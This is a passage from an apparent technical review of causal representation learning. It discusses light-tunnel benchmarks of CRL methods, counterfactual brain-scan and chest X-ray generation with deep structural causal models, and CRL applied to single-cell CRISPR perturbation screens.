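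Uselis and colleagues found partial evidence of this structure in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, large image models trained without causal objectives, and the degree of structure correlated with accuracy on unseen combinations. The correlation does not establish that the structure caused the accuracy, but together with the theorem it gives a reason to care about this kind of separation. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a 2025 review, is also more favourable than the earlier experiments. It cites evidence that disentangled features can improve performance under shift when a classifier uses only a few of them, because the classifier is then less likely to rely on spurious correlations.

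### Separated factors with and without a causal graph

A supporter of CRL could reply that most of these representations were disentangled but not causal. In the weather station example, separate variables for altitude and temperature were not enough, because adapting to Switzerland also required knowing which mechanism had stayed the same.

This reply works less well for the experiments with simple shapes. Their factors can vary independently, so the true causal graph has no arrows between them, and a perfectly disentangled representation already contains the right causal variables. The models had not learned how shape and position together produce pixels in places not covered by the training data. Montero and colleagues describe this as lacking a good causal model of the world, but recovering the latent variables would not fix it. The training data do not determine the mixing function outside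 their range unless its form is restricted, for example to polynomials.

The reply is stronger for the robot images, where the finger and the cube cannot occupy the same place. Some highly disentangled models produced images of the fingertip passing through the cube, which modelling the collision should prevent. But Dittadi and colleagues tested new colours and real photographs, not changes in how the finger and cube interact, so their results provide little evidence about whether modelling the collision would help. Correlated factors are a problem for disentanglement methods too. Schott and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the learned coordinates reproduced the correlations in the training data.

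The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from reinforcement learning. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CSR, a system that learns latent variables and a graph linking them to one another and to images, actions and rewards. It also learns a few numbers that describe how the current environment differs from earlier ones. In a new environment, it first re-estimates only those numbers. If its predictions remain poor, it adds latent variables, and it removes variables that the graph marks as irrelevant.

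One test used CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent learned the basic task, then faced three changes to it in turn. Scores are out of 500.

| Method | New cart mass and gravity | Friction that varies over time | New forces available to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 66 | 107 | 104 |
| Dreamer | 398 | 312 | 356 |
| AdaRL | 468 | 410 | 408 |
| CSR | 500 | 500 | 500 |

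DQN, which learns actions without a model of the environment, had not mastered even the basic task. Dreamer learns a model without a causal graph. AdaRL, an earlier method, adapts to changed distributions but cannot add variables, so the last two columns partly measure the ability to expand a model. CSR also did best on CoinRun, a platform game in which harder levels introduced new enemies, and on five selected Atari games with altered modes and difficulties. In Pong, it scored only slightly higher than Dreamer, 19.6 points to 18.0.

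CSR needed between 2,000 and 10,000 steps of experience in each new CartPole environment, compared with 50,000 for the original task. These results therefore show how quickly CSR adapts, whereas the studies of shapes and robots tested models without further training.

Yang and colleagues also ran CSR on the Atari games without its graph, and rewards rose more slowly and reached a lower level. This is evidence that the graph helped, but it doesn't show that the arrows had to be correct. The graph also removes redundant variables, which could speed up learning by itself, and nobody knows the true graph of an Atari game. A stricter test would take three models with the same separated factors that differ only in their graph, and compare them after a single mechanism changes. One model would have the true graph, one would have no graph, and one would have a wrong graph with the same number of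 arrows as the true one. None of the studies described here ran that comparison.

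## Tests on a physical optical experiment

Researchers can get real photographs with known latent variables by building the system that produces them. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe two computer-controlled devices they built for such tests, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. The light tunnel has a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two polarizers between them that motors can rotate. Sensors measure the light before, between and after the polarizers. The device works through a list of settings unattended and can take tens of thousands of images a day.

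The user chooses the experiment's settings, so the true values are known. Gamella and colleagues also used randomized experiments to check the causal graph that links settings to sensor readings. They caution that a missing arrow in the graph doesn't rule out an effect, because the effect may have been too weak to detect.

### What the camera records

The tests of CRL treat five settings as the latent variables: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles θ_1 and θ_2 of the polarizers. By Malus's law, the polarizers scale the light by cos²(θ_1 − θ_2). The most light passes when they are parallel, a quarter as much when they differ by 60 degrees, and none when they differ by 90 degrees. Real polarizers leak a little even when crossed, so a more accurate formula for each colour is

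fraction transmitted = (T_p − T_c) cos²(θ_1 − θ_2) + T_c

where T_p and T_c are the fractions transmitted when the polarizers are parallel and crossed. The leak differs between colours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that T_p is 40% for both blue and red, while T_c is 1% for blue and 0.1% for red. At 60 degrees, 10.8% of the blue light and 10.1% of the red gets through, so the colour barely changes. At 90 degrees, ten times as much blue gets through as red.

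The brightness settings are therefore easy to see in the image, but the polarizer angles are harder to see because the formula depends only on the difference between them. For example, polarizers at 10 and 40 degrees dim the light exactly as much as polarizers at 20 and 50. A network has to tell these cases apart by smaller cues, probably including reflections from the polarizers' frames.

Most of the theorems also assume that the image is a fixed function of the latents, X = G(S), and some can be extended to X = G(S) + N, where N is noise that does not depend on S. Neither form fits the light tunnel, because its noise depends on the latents. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the sensors in a complex way, and the sensors add noise of their own. The polarizers change the relative strength of these two kinds of noise.

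### Three methods on real and simulated images

Juan Gamella, Simon Bing and Jakob Runge used the light tunnel to test three methods in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They described it as a system "where these methods are expected to work". They also ran each method on data from a noise-free simulator, which used physical formulas for the sensors and a small neural network for the images. These are averages over five runs:

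| Method | Measure | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL | MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL | SHD | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | R² for each setting, from the coordinates assigned to it | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² for a setting, from coordinates assigned elsewhere | 0.620 | 0.636 |
| Multiview CRL | R² for each setting | Colours recovered, angles not | About the same |

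Buchholz and colleagues developed contrastive CRL. To test it, Gamella, Bing and Runge drew the five settings from a linear SCM with Gaussian noise, as the theorem requires. They took 10,000 images under ordinary conditions and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each of which shifted the average of one setting. The method recovered the settings and the graph fairly well from the simulated images. It recovered neither from the real ones, and its five runs gave very different graphs. The researchers had set the number of arrows the method kept, so each misplaced arrow counts twice in the SHD, once as missing and once as extra. An SHD of 2 means one misplaced arrow, and 7.6 means nearly four.

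CITRIS received a sequence of 100,000 images and a record of which setting, if any, the experimenters had just changed. Red varied at random, green followed red and blue followed green. The second polarizer turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. CITRIS failed on both the real and the simulated sequence. The coordinates it assigned to a setting contained almost no information about that setting.

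The last CITRIS row in the table is less certain. In the paper's hyperparameter search, the same main settings gave an R² of 0.193 for the assigned coordinates and 0.207 for the others, compared with 0.092 and 0.620 on the real data in the main experiment. Both results support the same conclusion, because a successful run would have scored near 1 for the assigned coordinates.

Multiview CRL, the method of Yao, Xu and colleagues, looks for information that several views share. The four views were the camera image, the readings that depend only on colour, and one sensor for each of the two angles. The image shares the three colours with the second view and one angle with each angle sensor. The method recovered the colours moderately well. In one typical setting from the hyperparameter search, R² was 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue, but only 0.38 for each angle.

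The poor result for the angles is surprising because each angle sensor gives an almost perfect linear reading of its angle, so the method only had to find the same quantity in the image. In that run, the coordinates meant for the colours predicted the second angle better (R² = 0.64) than the coordinates meant for that angle. The colour coordinates could predict the angle without containing it because the SCM linked the angles to the colours.

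### Ruling out simpler explanations

The images contained enough information to predict the settings. Gamella, Bing and Runge trained a small network on 5,000 images labelled with the true settings, and it predicted the settings in new images with an R² of 0.976 on the data for the first and third methods and 0.914 on the CITRIS data. When they trained the image encoder from Multiview CRL with labels, it recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993. The encoder could therefore extract the angles, but training it with the method's own objective did not achieve this.

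To guard against errors in their own code, the researchers used the original implementations where possible and first ran them on synthetic data that replicated the original papers' settings. They also searched over hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size. For Contrastive CRL, 54 combinations gave average recovery scores between 0.18 and 0.36, and no average SHD was below 6. The best of the 18 CITRIS combinations scored 0.193 for the assigned coordinates, and four failed to train.

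After these searches, a poorly chosen learning rate is an unlikely explanation, but they covered only a small part of what a user can vary. Contrastive CRL needed a deeper image encoder than the original code had, and it failed when the noise terms in the SCM had a nonzero mean. In theory, that mean should not matter, because it only shifts the zero point of a scale, which a flexible encoder can absorb. Another architecture or another way of preparing the images might have worked.

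### Wrong assumptions or failed training

The simulator helps distinguish two reasons a method might fail. If a method works on simulated images and fails on real ones, the real data probably violate one of its assumptions. If it fails on both, noise cannot be the main cause, and the problem is more likely to be training.

Contrastive CRL fits the first pattern. Gamella, Bing and Runge attribute its failure to noise, which may hide the small differences between environments that the method has to detect. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the simulator also smooths away fine details such as reflections. Adding only realistic noise to the simulated images would be a cleaner test. Sample size may also matter, since the method succeeded with 60,000 noise-free images but might need many more if the images are noisy.

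Multiview CRL fits the second pattern, probably because training found the obvious colour signal and missed the faint one from the polarizers. The failure of CITRIS remains unexplained, though the researchers suspect that a problem in one of its many parts, such as the encoder, spreads to the others. They suggest a simpler experiment in which only the three colours vary.

The data may also have violated the assumption of injectivity, which requires that different inputs always give different images. The researchers originally wrote that this was the case, and the paper now carries an erratum on this point and on one of its metrics. The claim cannot always be true, because when all three lights are off, the image is dark whatever the angles are. Such cases could invalidate a theorem's guarantee, but they don't explain an R² near 0.1 for CITRIS, since the network trained with labels could recover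 the inputs from the same kind of images.

### A partial reply about the metrics

The closest thing to a reply is *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* by Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), a group that includes researchers behind Multiview CRL. The paper cites the light tunnel results and, like Joshi and colleagues, objects that the usual scores can mislead when latents are related. In the finger and block model, a coordinate equal to the finger's position F predicts the block's position B with an R² of 0.64 because F and B are correlated. A high score for an unwanted variable therefore doesn't prove that the method failed to separate the two variables.

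Their alternative, T-MEX, tests whether a learned coordinate still depends on a latent variable once all the other true latents are known. For example, a coordinate equal to F passes because it doesn't change with B when F is held fixed, while F + 0.5B fails because it does. T-MEX counts the coordinate-latent pairs whose results differ from the theory's predictions, so a lower score is better.

In a simulation, Yao and colleagues compared a well-trained representation of one latent, Z_1, with a copy they had deliberately contaminated with two other latents.

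| Representation | T-MEX | R² for Z_1 | R² for Z_2 | R² for Z_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The contaminated representation looks better separated when judged by how far R² falls for the unwanted variables. T-MEX ranks the two representations correctly, but it can only be computed when the true latents are known, as they are in the light tunnel.

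This criticism weakens one part of the case against Multiview CRL, namely the high scores for settings that a pair of views did not share. It does not change the main result, because the method should have predicted the shared angles almost perfectly and did not. The developers of Contrastive CRL and CITRIS do not appear to have published replies.

### What later researchers did with the light tunnel

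Later work has mostly used the light tunnel for other problems, and no CRL method appears to have recovered all five settings from its images since then. *CIDER-FM* (2026) used the same dataset to predict how a light sensor responds to an intervention on red, with green and blue measured and both polarizers hidden. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) used light tunnel images to test linear predictors trained on the output of a fixed CLIP model. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) trained classifiers in two environments and tested them in a third.

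The polarizers are difficult even for methods that are given the variables and only have to find the arrows between them. Two standard methods tested by Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann found the strong linear effects of the colours but struggled with the angles. *EML-CD* (2026) tried to recover the graph among six measured variables. Its best version had an SHD of 4, and every arrow it drew was correct, but it found only a third of the true ones. The basic version adds up a separate effect for each cause, so it cannot represent Malus's law. Turning the first polarizer from 0 to 90 degrees makes the image darker when the second is at 0 degrees, but brighter when the second is at 90. A learner that recovered the angles from images would therefore still face a difficult problem if it also had to find their effects.

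### How far the results generalize

The light tunnel physically mixes the settings into images, but the causal relations among the settings come from an SCM that the experimenters wrote in software, sending its values to the lights and motors. The experiment can therefore test assumptions about the mixing function, but not whether the latent variables in natural systems follow an SCM of the assumed form, or whether anyone could intervene on them one at a time.

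The sample of methods is also small and not random. Gamella, Bing and Runge chose one method from each of three families, partly based on whether usable code was available. Failure on five latents in a closed box is still a bad sign for harder tasks, although success would not have shown that a method works elsewhere.

Their experiment also did not measure robustness. A smaller experiment in *The Causal Chambers* did, using measured variables instead of learned ones. Linear regressions predicted the reading of the first infrared sensor, which the three colours determine. A regression on the colours alone had the most stable error across environments. Adding other variables lowered the error in training but raised it when an intervention affected those variables. This stability is the benefit CRL promises, but here the causal variables were already available.

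### Engineering as an obstacle

Gamella, Bing and Runge argue that CRL researchers have responded to the lack of applications mainly by proving theorems under weaker assumptions. They consider the theory already quite advanced and think the field needs equal effort on reliable software. They found that public, documented and tested code was often missing, and they needed help from the developers of two of the methods. Researchers usually validate a new method on synthetic data they generated to match their own assumptions, which Gamella and colleagues call an inherent conflict of interest. Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about causal discovery, a neighbouring field that looks for causal relationships among measured variables. They write that researchers there produce new methods quickly but still evaluate them on toy datasets with simple metrics.

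CITRIS and Multiview CRL both failed even without noise, on images that a small network trained with labels could read, which supports the argument about engineering. The Contrastive CRL software, by contrast, worked on the simulated images, but the method had no way to handle noise that varies with the latents. Better engineering might reduce that problem, but the method's guarantee would not apply to an ordinary camera without a theorem that covers such noise.

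## Counterfactual images from models with a given causal graph

The methods tested on the light tunnel had to find its five settings from photographs. A deep structural causal model starts with labels for such variables, which for medical images might be each patient's age, sex and diagnosis. Researchers usually supply the causal graph as well, so training only has to learn the mechanisms, including the one that produces the image from its causes. Researchers can therefore use these models to test whether a known causal graph is useful, but not whether a method can recover the variables.

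Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) introduced the approach in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*. They used neural networks for the mechanisms and assumed that the graph is correct and that no hidden variable affects more than one of the observed variables. They aimed to produce counterfactual images, such as a picture of how a particular person's brain would look if that person were older.

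### Adding ten years to a brain scan

Their brain model has five variables: age A, sex G, brain volume B, the volume V of the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities in the brain) and the MRI scan X. Age and sex have no causes in the model. The other three mechanisms are

B := f_B(A, G, U_B)

V := f_V(A, B, U_V)

X := f_X(B, V, U_X)

Suppose we have a scan of a 60-year-old and want to know how it would look if the person were 70. The calculation has the same three steps as for the weather station: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers U_B, U_V and U_X from the scan and the recorded variables. Action sets the age to 70. Prediction then recomputes brain volume, ventricle volume and the scan, in that order. Sex stays the same because age does not affect it.

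The ventricle mechanism gives a numerical example if we ignore brain volume. Let V := m(A) + s(A) × U_V, where U_V is a standard Gaussian. With invented numbers, the average m is 30 ml at age 60 and 38 ml at age 70, and the spread s is 10 ml and 12 ml. If this person's ventricles measure 45 ml at 60, U_V is (45 − 30)/10 = 1.5. At 70 they would measure 38 + 1.5 × 12 = 56 ml, which is well above the average for that age because they were already large at 60.

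### How a network infers the noise behind an image

Abduction requires running each mechanism backwards. The ventricle formula is a simple normalizing flow, which is a chain of steps that can each be undone exactly. Flows work well for single numbers, but they need a lot of computation for images because every step must handle as many values as the image has pixels.

For the scan itself, Pawlowski and colleagues used a VAE. It splits the image noise into a short code z, which the encoder estimates, and a separate noise value for each pixel. If the pixel noise has a constant spread, the counterfactual image is

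X′ = X + μ(z, PA′) − μ(z, PA)

where μ is the decoder's output, PA the real values of the image's causes and PA′ the new ones. If a pixel has brightness 120 and the decoder gives 110 for the real causes and 95 for the new ones, the new brightness is 105. The decoder's output may be blurry, but the formula only adds a difference to the original scan, so details such as the folds of the cortex survive. The weak point is the code z, because the encoder only approximates the inverse of the decoder.

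Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. If the steps are deterministic, they can also run backwards, from a real image to the noise that would have produced it. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines a counterfactual as the result of running the steps backwards and then regenerating the image with the new causes. As recently as 2024, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues wrote in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* that diffusion models offered no straightforward way to infer the noise, and that nobody had yet combined them with a graph of several interacting variables.

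### From digits to medical scans

Pawlowski and colleagues first tested their approach on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are brighter. A program had produced the digits, so it could also produce the true counterfactuals. When the researchers increased the thickness by two units, the full causal model had an average pixel error of 17.6. The error was 31.8 for a model that included the effects of thickness and brightness on the image but not the effect of thickness on brightness, and 41.6 for a model with no links. On brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, the changes looked plausible, but there were no true counterfactuals to compare them with.

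De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) produced sharper images in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*. They used a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of codes, to generate brain scans and chest X-rays of 192 by 192 pixels. When they requested a different numeral on the digits, a classifier recognized it in the result 99.5% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the 2020 model.

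They also found that a model can leave an image almost unchanged when the image's causes change, because the inferred noise already contains enough information to redraw the original. To fix this, they trained predictors to estimate the causes from an image, then fine-tuned the image mechanism until the estimates matched the requested values. On the brain scans, this reduced the error in ventricle volume after an intervention on that volume from about 3.9 ml to 1.8 ml. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the same predictors guided the fine-tuning and measured the error. *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis* (2026) cites evidence that such predictors rely on spurious cues or on the wrong part of a medical image, and instead uses outlines of anatomical structures to guide the fine-tuning.

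Researchers have also built models that generate counterfactual three-dimensional scans, which *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) examines. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) adapts large pretrained image models to generate counterfactual chest X-rays.

### Three tests that need no true counterfactual

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) proposed tests for real images in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*. Let F(X, PA, PA′) be the image a model returns when the causes change from PA to PA′, and let R read the causes from an image. The tests measure how far a model departs from three equations:

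- Composition: F(X, PA, PA) = X. Changing nothing returns the same image.
- Effectiveness: R(F(X, PA, PA′)) = PA′. The new image shows the requested values.
- Reversibility: F(F(X, PA, PA′), PA′, PA) = X. Undoing the change restores the original. This applies only if the true mechanism is invertible.

The table shows their results when the request was to change the numeral in an image of a coloured digit. A GAN is an image generator trained to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, misclassifies as real.

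| Model | Composition error | Correct numeral | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the original | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| VAE without its encoder | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| VAE | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |
| GAN | 4.9 | 94.3% | 9.2 |

A model that returns the original image unchanged gets perfect scores on two tests, although it is useless. The VAE without an encoder draws the right numeral but loses the original handwriting. Improving one score can also worsen another. When Monteiro and colleagues kept only eight layers of inferred codes for photographs of faces, instead of all 42, the effectiveness score for adding or removing a smile rose from 0.85 to 0.93, but the composition error rose from 3.7 to 20.9.

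Correlated causes made the task harder. When each numeral had its own range of colours, changing the numeral also shifted the colour, and the VAE's colour error rose from 1.3 to 10.7 percentage points. Knowing the graph did not make up for combinations of numeral and colour that were missing from the data. Resampling the training images to weaken the correlation reduced the error only to 6.4 points, but it reduced the error to 2.3 points when 1% of the images had random colours.

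Melistas and colleagues compared a VAE, a hierarchical VAE and a GAN on digits, faces and brain scans. They left out the test of reversibility, because some interventions cannot be undone, and added tests of realism and of unnecessary changes. The hierarchical VAE did best on most measures. On brain scans, its composition error was 3.4, against 18.9 for the VAE and 24.3 for the GAN. But on faces, its F1 score for baldness after interventions on age was only 0.02, probably because few people in the training photographs were bald. It also did not scale to images of 256 by 256 pixels.

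### Two models that agree on every experiment

A model can pass all three tests perfectly and still give the wrong counterfactual. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) give a simple example in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*. A fair coin sets T to 0 or 1, and the noise U is uniform between 0 and 1. Two models compute Y from them:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y when T = 1 | U | U |
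| Y when T = 0 | U − 1 | −U |
| Noise inferred from T = 0 and Y = −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Y if T had been 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In both models, Y is uniform between 0 and 1 when T is 1, and uniform between −1 and 0 when T is 0. No hidden variable affects both T and Y, so Y has the same distributions when an experimenter sets T. No number of observations or experiments of this kind can show which model is right, yet the models disagree about what would have happened in this one case. Both also satisfy composition, effectiveness and reversibility exactly.

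The same thing can happen with the brain scan. If the ventricle mechanism were m(A) − s(A) × U_V for people over 65, the volumes at each age would have the same distribution as before. But the person with 45 ml at age 60 would have 38 − 18 = 20 ml at age 70, instead of 56.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that, under some smoothness conditions, the counterfactual is unique if the noise and the outcome are single numbers and the outcome always rises with the noise. People then keep their rank, so someone with unusually large ventricles at 60 would also have unusually large ones at 70. Scans of different people cannot confirm this assumption about ageing. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using a second scan of the same person some years later as an approximate check.

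In some applications, background knowledge justifies the assumption. For example, a faster network connection always lets a video download faster. In *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) predicted what download speeds would have been if a video player had chosen a different picture quality. They used a simulator that could supply the true answers. When picture quality was chosen at random in the training data, their squared error was about 4% of the squared error of a standard method, which assumes that picture quality doesn't affect download speed.

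Because an image needs many noise values, the rotation problem from the block and lamp example returns. A second model can rotate Gaussian noise for patients over 65 and leave it alone for everyone else. It produces the same distribution of images at every age as the first model, but pairs each younger brain with a different older one. In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) warn that earlier image models cannot support causal claims because they lacked an analysis of this problem. They remove the ambiguity by requiring the mechanism to turn noise into images with the least total squared movement. For a fixed noise distribution, and under some conditions on the densities, only one mechanism does this. The requirement also extends the idea of keeping one's rank to many dimensions. However, the resulting counterfactuals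 are correct only if the real mechanism has this form, which is not guaranteed for brain ageing.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman measure the ambiguity by training a second model to fit the data as well as the first while disagreeing with its counterfactuals as much as possible. For the brightness of the digits, any disagreement made the fit worse, as the theorem predicts. For an artificial mechanism with two noise values, the models could disagree by about as much as the intervention changed the outcome.

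### Training classifiers on counterfactual X-rays

A counterfactual image that is wrong for a particular patient may still be useful for training. If most of the men in a dataset are healthy and most of the women are ill, a classifier may use sex as evidence of disease. Adding synthetic images of ill men and healthy women could prevent this.

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) tested the idea in *To do(x) or not to do(x)* on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They selected training images so that effusion was more common in women, with a split of up to 95% to 5% in most settings, and tested on images without this selection. Their graph has arrows from age to effusion and from both to lung volume. They added one synthetic image for each training image, so that the synthetic set reversed the proportions of healthy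 and ill patients for each sex.

The experiments compared three ways of treating the other variables when one changes. The deterministic method keeps them fixed, the undirected method adjusts them according to their correlations, and the causal method adjusts only the effects of the changed variable. Each method either altered a real image or generated a new one. The scores are AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, averaged over 21 combinations of bias and share of labelled images. Without synthetic images, the average was 78.90%.

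| Method | Altered real images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 79.79 | 80.65 |
| Undirected | 81.54 | 82.15 |
| Causal | 81.67 | 82.33 |

Synthetic images helped, and modelling the relations between variables helped further. But the direction of the arrows in the causal graph added less than 0.2 points, and counterfactuals of real patients did worse on average than entirely new images. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the counterfactuals' worse results to their lack of variety when few labelled images are available. When all images were labelled, the three methods performed similarly.

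Some of the gain did not come from removing the bias, since new images from the causal method raised the AUC from 78.3 to 87.2 even when sex and disease were uncorrelated and only 1% of the images were labelled. When every man in the training data was healthy and every woman ill, new images raised the AUC only from 50, which is chance, to about 52. As with the coloured digits, the generator had no examples of the missing combinations. The study did not compare synthetic images with reweighting the real ones or with ordinary transformations such as small rotations, so it does not show that these gains require a generative model.

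The benefit carried over to MIMIC, a separate set of chest X-rays. With 10% of the CheXpert training images labelled, the AUC on MIMIC was 87.3 without synthetic images, 89.7 with causal counterfactuals, 89.4 with undirected ones and 89.1 with deterministic ones. Causal direction made more difference to fairness between age groups than to overall AUC. The undirected method changed a patient's apparent age when it changed the disease, which strengthened the existing link between old age and effusion. Adding synthetic images reduced the AUC gap between the best and worst age groups on MIMIC from 8.7 points to 7.0 with the undirected method and 5.2 with the causal one. The deterministic method, which leaves age unchanged, achieved most of that improvement, reducing the gap to 5.5.

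The causal model can lose its advantage if its graph is wrong. When Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the graph's arrows in a separate test on coloured digits, the model did about as badly as the worse of the other two methods for each intervention.

Counterfactual images could also help audit a classifier. An auditor might change the lung size in an X-ray, keep the disease the same and check whether the diagnosis changes. But when Ibrahim and colleagues changed lung size with their causal model, the disease status predicted by a separate model also changed in about 31% of images. If the classifier's diagnosis changed, the auditor could not easily tell whether the classifier or the image generator was at fault. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) avoids the generator by searching for a similar image that the classifier assigns to the other class. Here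 "causal" refers to what causes the classifier's decision, so the method needs no model of how disease or ageing changes the body.

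## Results on cell perturbation, climate and ecological data

Biologists usually know which gene they edited in a cell, but not which processes changed as a result. CRL is meant for roughly this situation, and several groups have applied it to single-cell perturbation screens. In these screens, researchers use CRISPR to switch off or boost chosen genes in many thousands of cells. A barcode in each cell records the edit, and sequencing counts the RNA copies made from thousands of genes. Cells with the same edited gene form one environment, and unedited cells form the ordinary one.

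Most of the studies below use a 2019 screen by Norman and colleagues, who boosted about 100 genes in leukaemia cells, singly and in more than 100 pairs. A 2022 screen by Replogle and colleagues covers around two million cells and ten thousand edited genes. Lobentanzer, Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models*, explain that researchers are pushing for such data because causes are hard to separate from correlations in ordinary molecular measurements. But sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after an edit, which rules out methods that need counterfactual pairs.

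### What a latent variable could be in a cell

Many genes act in groups, so the activity of a biological process, such as cell division, is a natural latent variable. The mixing function maps the activities of these processes to RNA counts.

An edit can change more than one such variable. The edited gene may take part in several processes, and one process may affect another before anyone measures the cell. Suppose process A drives process B, with B := 0.5A + U_B, and an edit raises A by 2 units. By the time of sequencing, hours or days later, B has risen by 1 on average, although the edit changed only the mechanism of A. This edit can be modeled with A as its only target if the method allows arrows between latents, but otherwise both A and B have to be targets.

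A model's success on real data can be judged by whether it predicts unseen interventions better than other models, or by whether its variables and causal arrows agree with known biology or physics. The strictest standard is proof that the model recovered the true latent variables. None of the studies below meets that standard on real data, because doing so would require evidence that the assumptions behind the proof hold in the cell or the climate. The studies prove recovery under stated assumptions or demonstrate it in simulations, then apply the two weaker standards to real measurements.

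### Edits that shift only a few processes

Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022) applied the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis almost literally in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*. In their model, sVAE+, each edit shifts the averages of only a few latents. The model is given the edit but must infer which latents it targets, with a preference for fewer targets. This preference helps exclude rotated latents, because each edit would shift more of them.

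sVAE+ has no arrows between latents, so it would list both A and B as targets in the example above. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that feedback between processes can make sparsity a poor assumption, especially long after the edit. On the Norman screen, they found that each edit affected several latents.

In simulations with 15 latents, an ordinary VAE had an MCC of 0.46, an earlier sparse method had 0.72, and sVAE+ scored higher than both. For the Norman screen, Lopez and colleagues held out the 30 edits with the largest effects, then let each model learn how a held-out edit shifts the latents while keeping the decoder fixed. Because the models saw cells with the held-out edits, this test measures how well the existing latents can describe a new edit, not whether the model can predict its effect in advance.

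The average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 775.33 for sVAE+ and 776.26 for the ordinary VAE. The gap is small but exceeds the variation between training runs. sVAE+ also did best in most tests on the Replogle screen, where each test held out a whole biological pathway. Edits to genes from related pathways had similar effects on the latents, which shows some agreement with known biology.

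### Predicting the effect of two edits from one at a time

Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, added arrows between the latents and tried the harder task of predicting the effects of pairs of edits that the model had never seen. They trained on unedited cells and cells with one of 105 edits, then tested on 112 pairs. Their theorem for soft interventions guarantees that the effects of such pairs can be predicted with unlimited data if each edit in the pair targets a different latent and the other assumptions hold.

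The model generates an edited version of an unedited cell by the same three steps as for counterfactual images. The edit shifts the latent variable it targets. No cell is measured both before and after an edit, so training compares the population of generated cells with the population of cells that were actually edited. For a pair of edits, the model applies both shifts at once.

A small example without noise shows what the latent model could add. All levels start at zero, and a gene's expression equals B². One edit raises A by 2, which raises B by 1, and another raises B by 1 directly. Each edit alone gives an expression of 1. Together they raise B to 2, so the expression is 4, whereas adding the two separate effects would predict 2. If the expression were B instead of B², adding the effects would give the right answer, and the latent model would have no advantage.

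Zhang and colleagues report an average R² of 0.98 over all 5,000 genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes that changed most. Most genes barely respond to an edit, so a model can get a high R² over all genes without predicting any change. For example, if ordinary expression levels have a variance of 1 across genes and the edit adds unrelated changes with a variance of 0.02, a model that predicts no change would have an R² of about 0.98. The R² over the 20 most-changed genes is a better test. For some pairs, the model generated the wrong subpopulations of cells.

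To make the causal graph readable, Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of latents from 105 to seven, each standing for a group of edited genes. The graph includes links from the gene DUSP9 to MAPK1 and ETS2, for which Norman and colleagues had already found evidence. This is a modest check, because MAPK1 and ETS2 belong to the same group and the two links are therefore a single arrow in the graph. The seven-latent model is also not the one that produced the scores for pairs.

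### When most processes never change

Most theorems that rely on interventions require data in which every latent variable is changed. A screen that edits 100 genes probably leaves many cellular processes unaffected. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* that information about these background processes then mixes into the variables meant to describe the edits. Their model, PerturbedVAE, has one block of latent variables for the background and another for the responses to edits, with causal arrows between the variables in the second block.

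Their theorem recovers the responsive latents up to order, scale and shift, and the background only as a block. With d responsive latents, it requires the ordinary environment and 2d others in which the means and variances of the noise change in sufficiently different ways. For each responsive latent, some environment must also remove the influence of that latent's causes. The theorem further assumes a smooth, invertible mixing function and linear relations with Gaussian noise.

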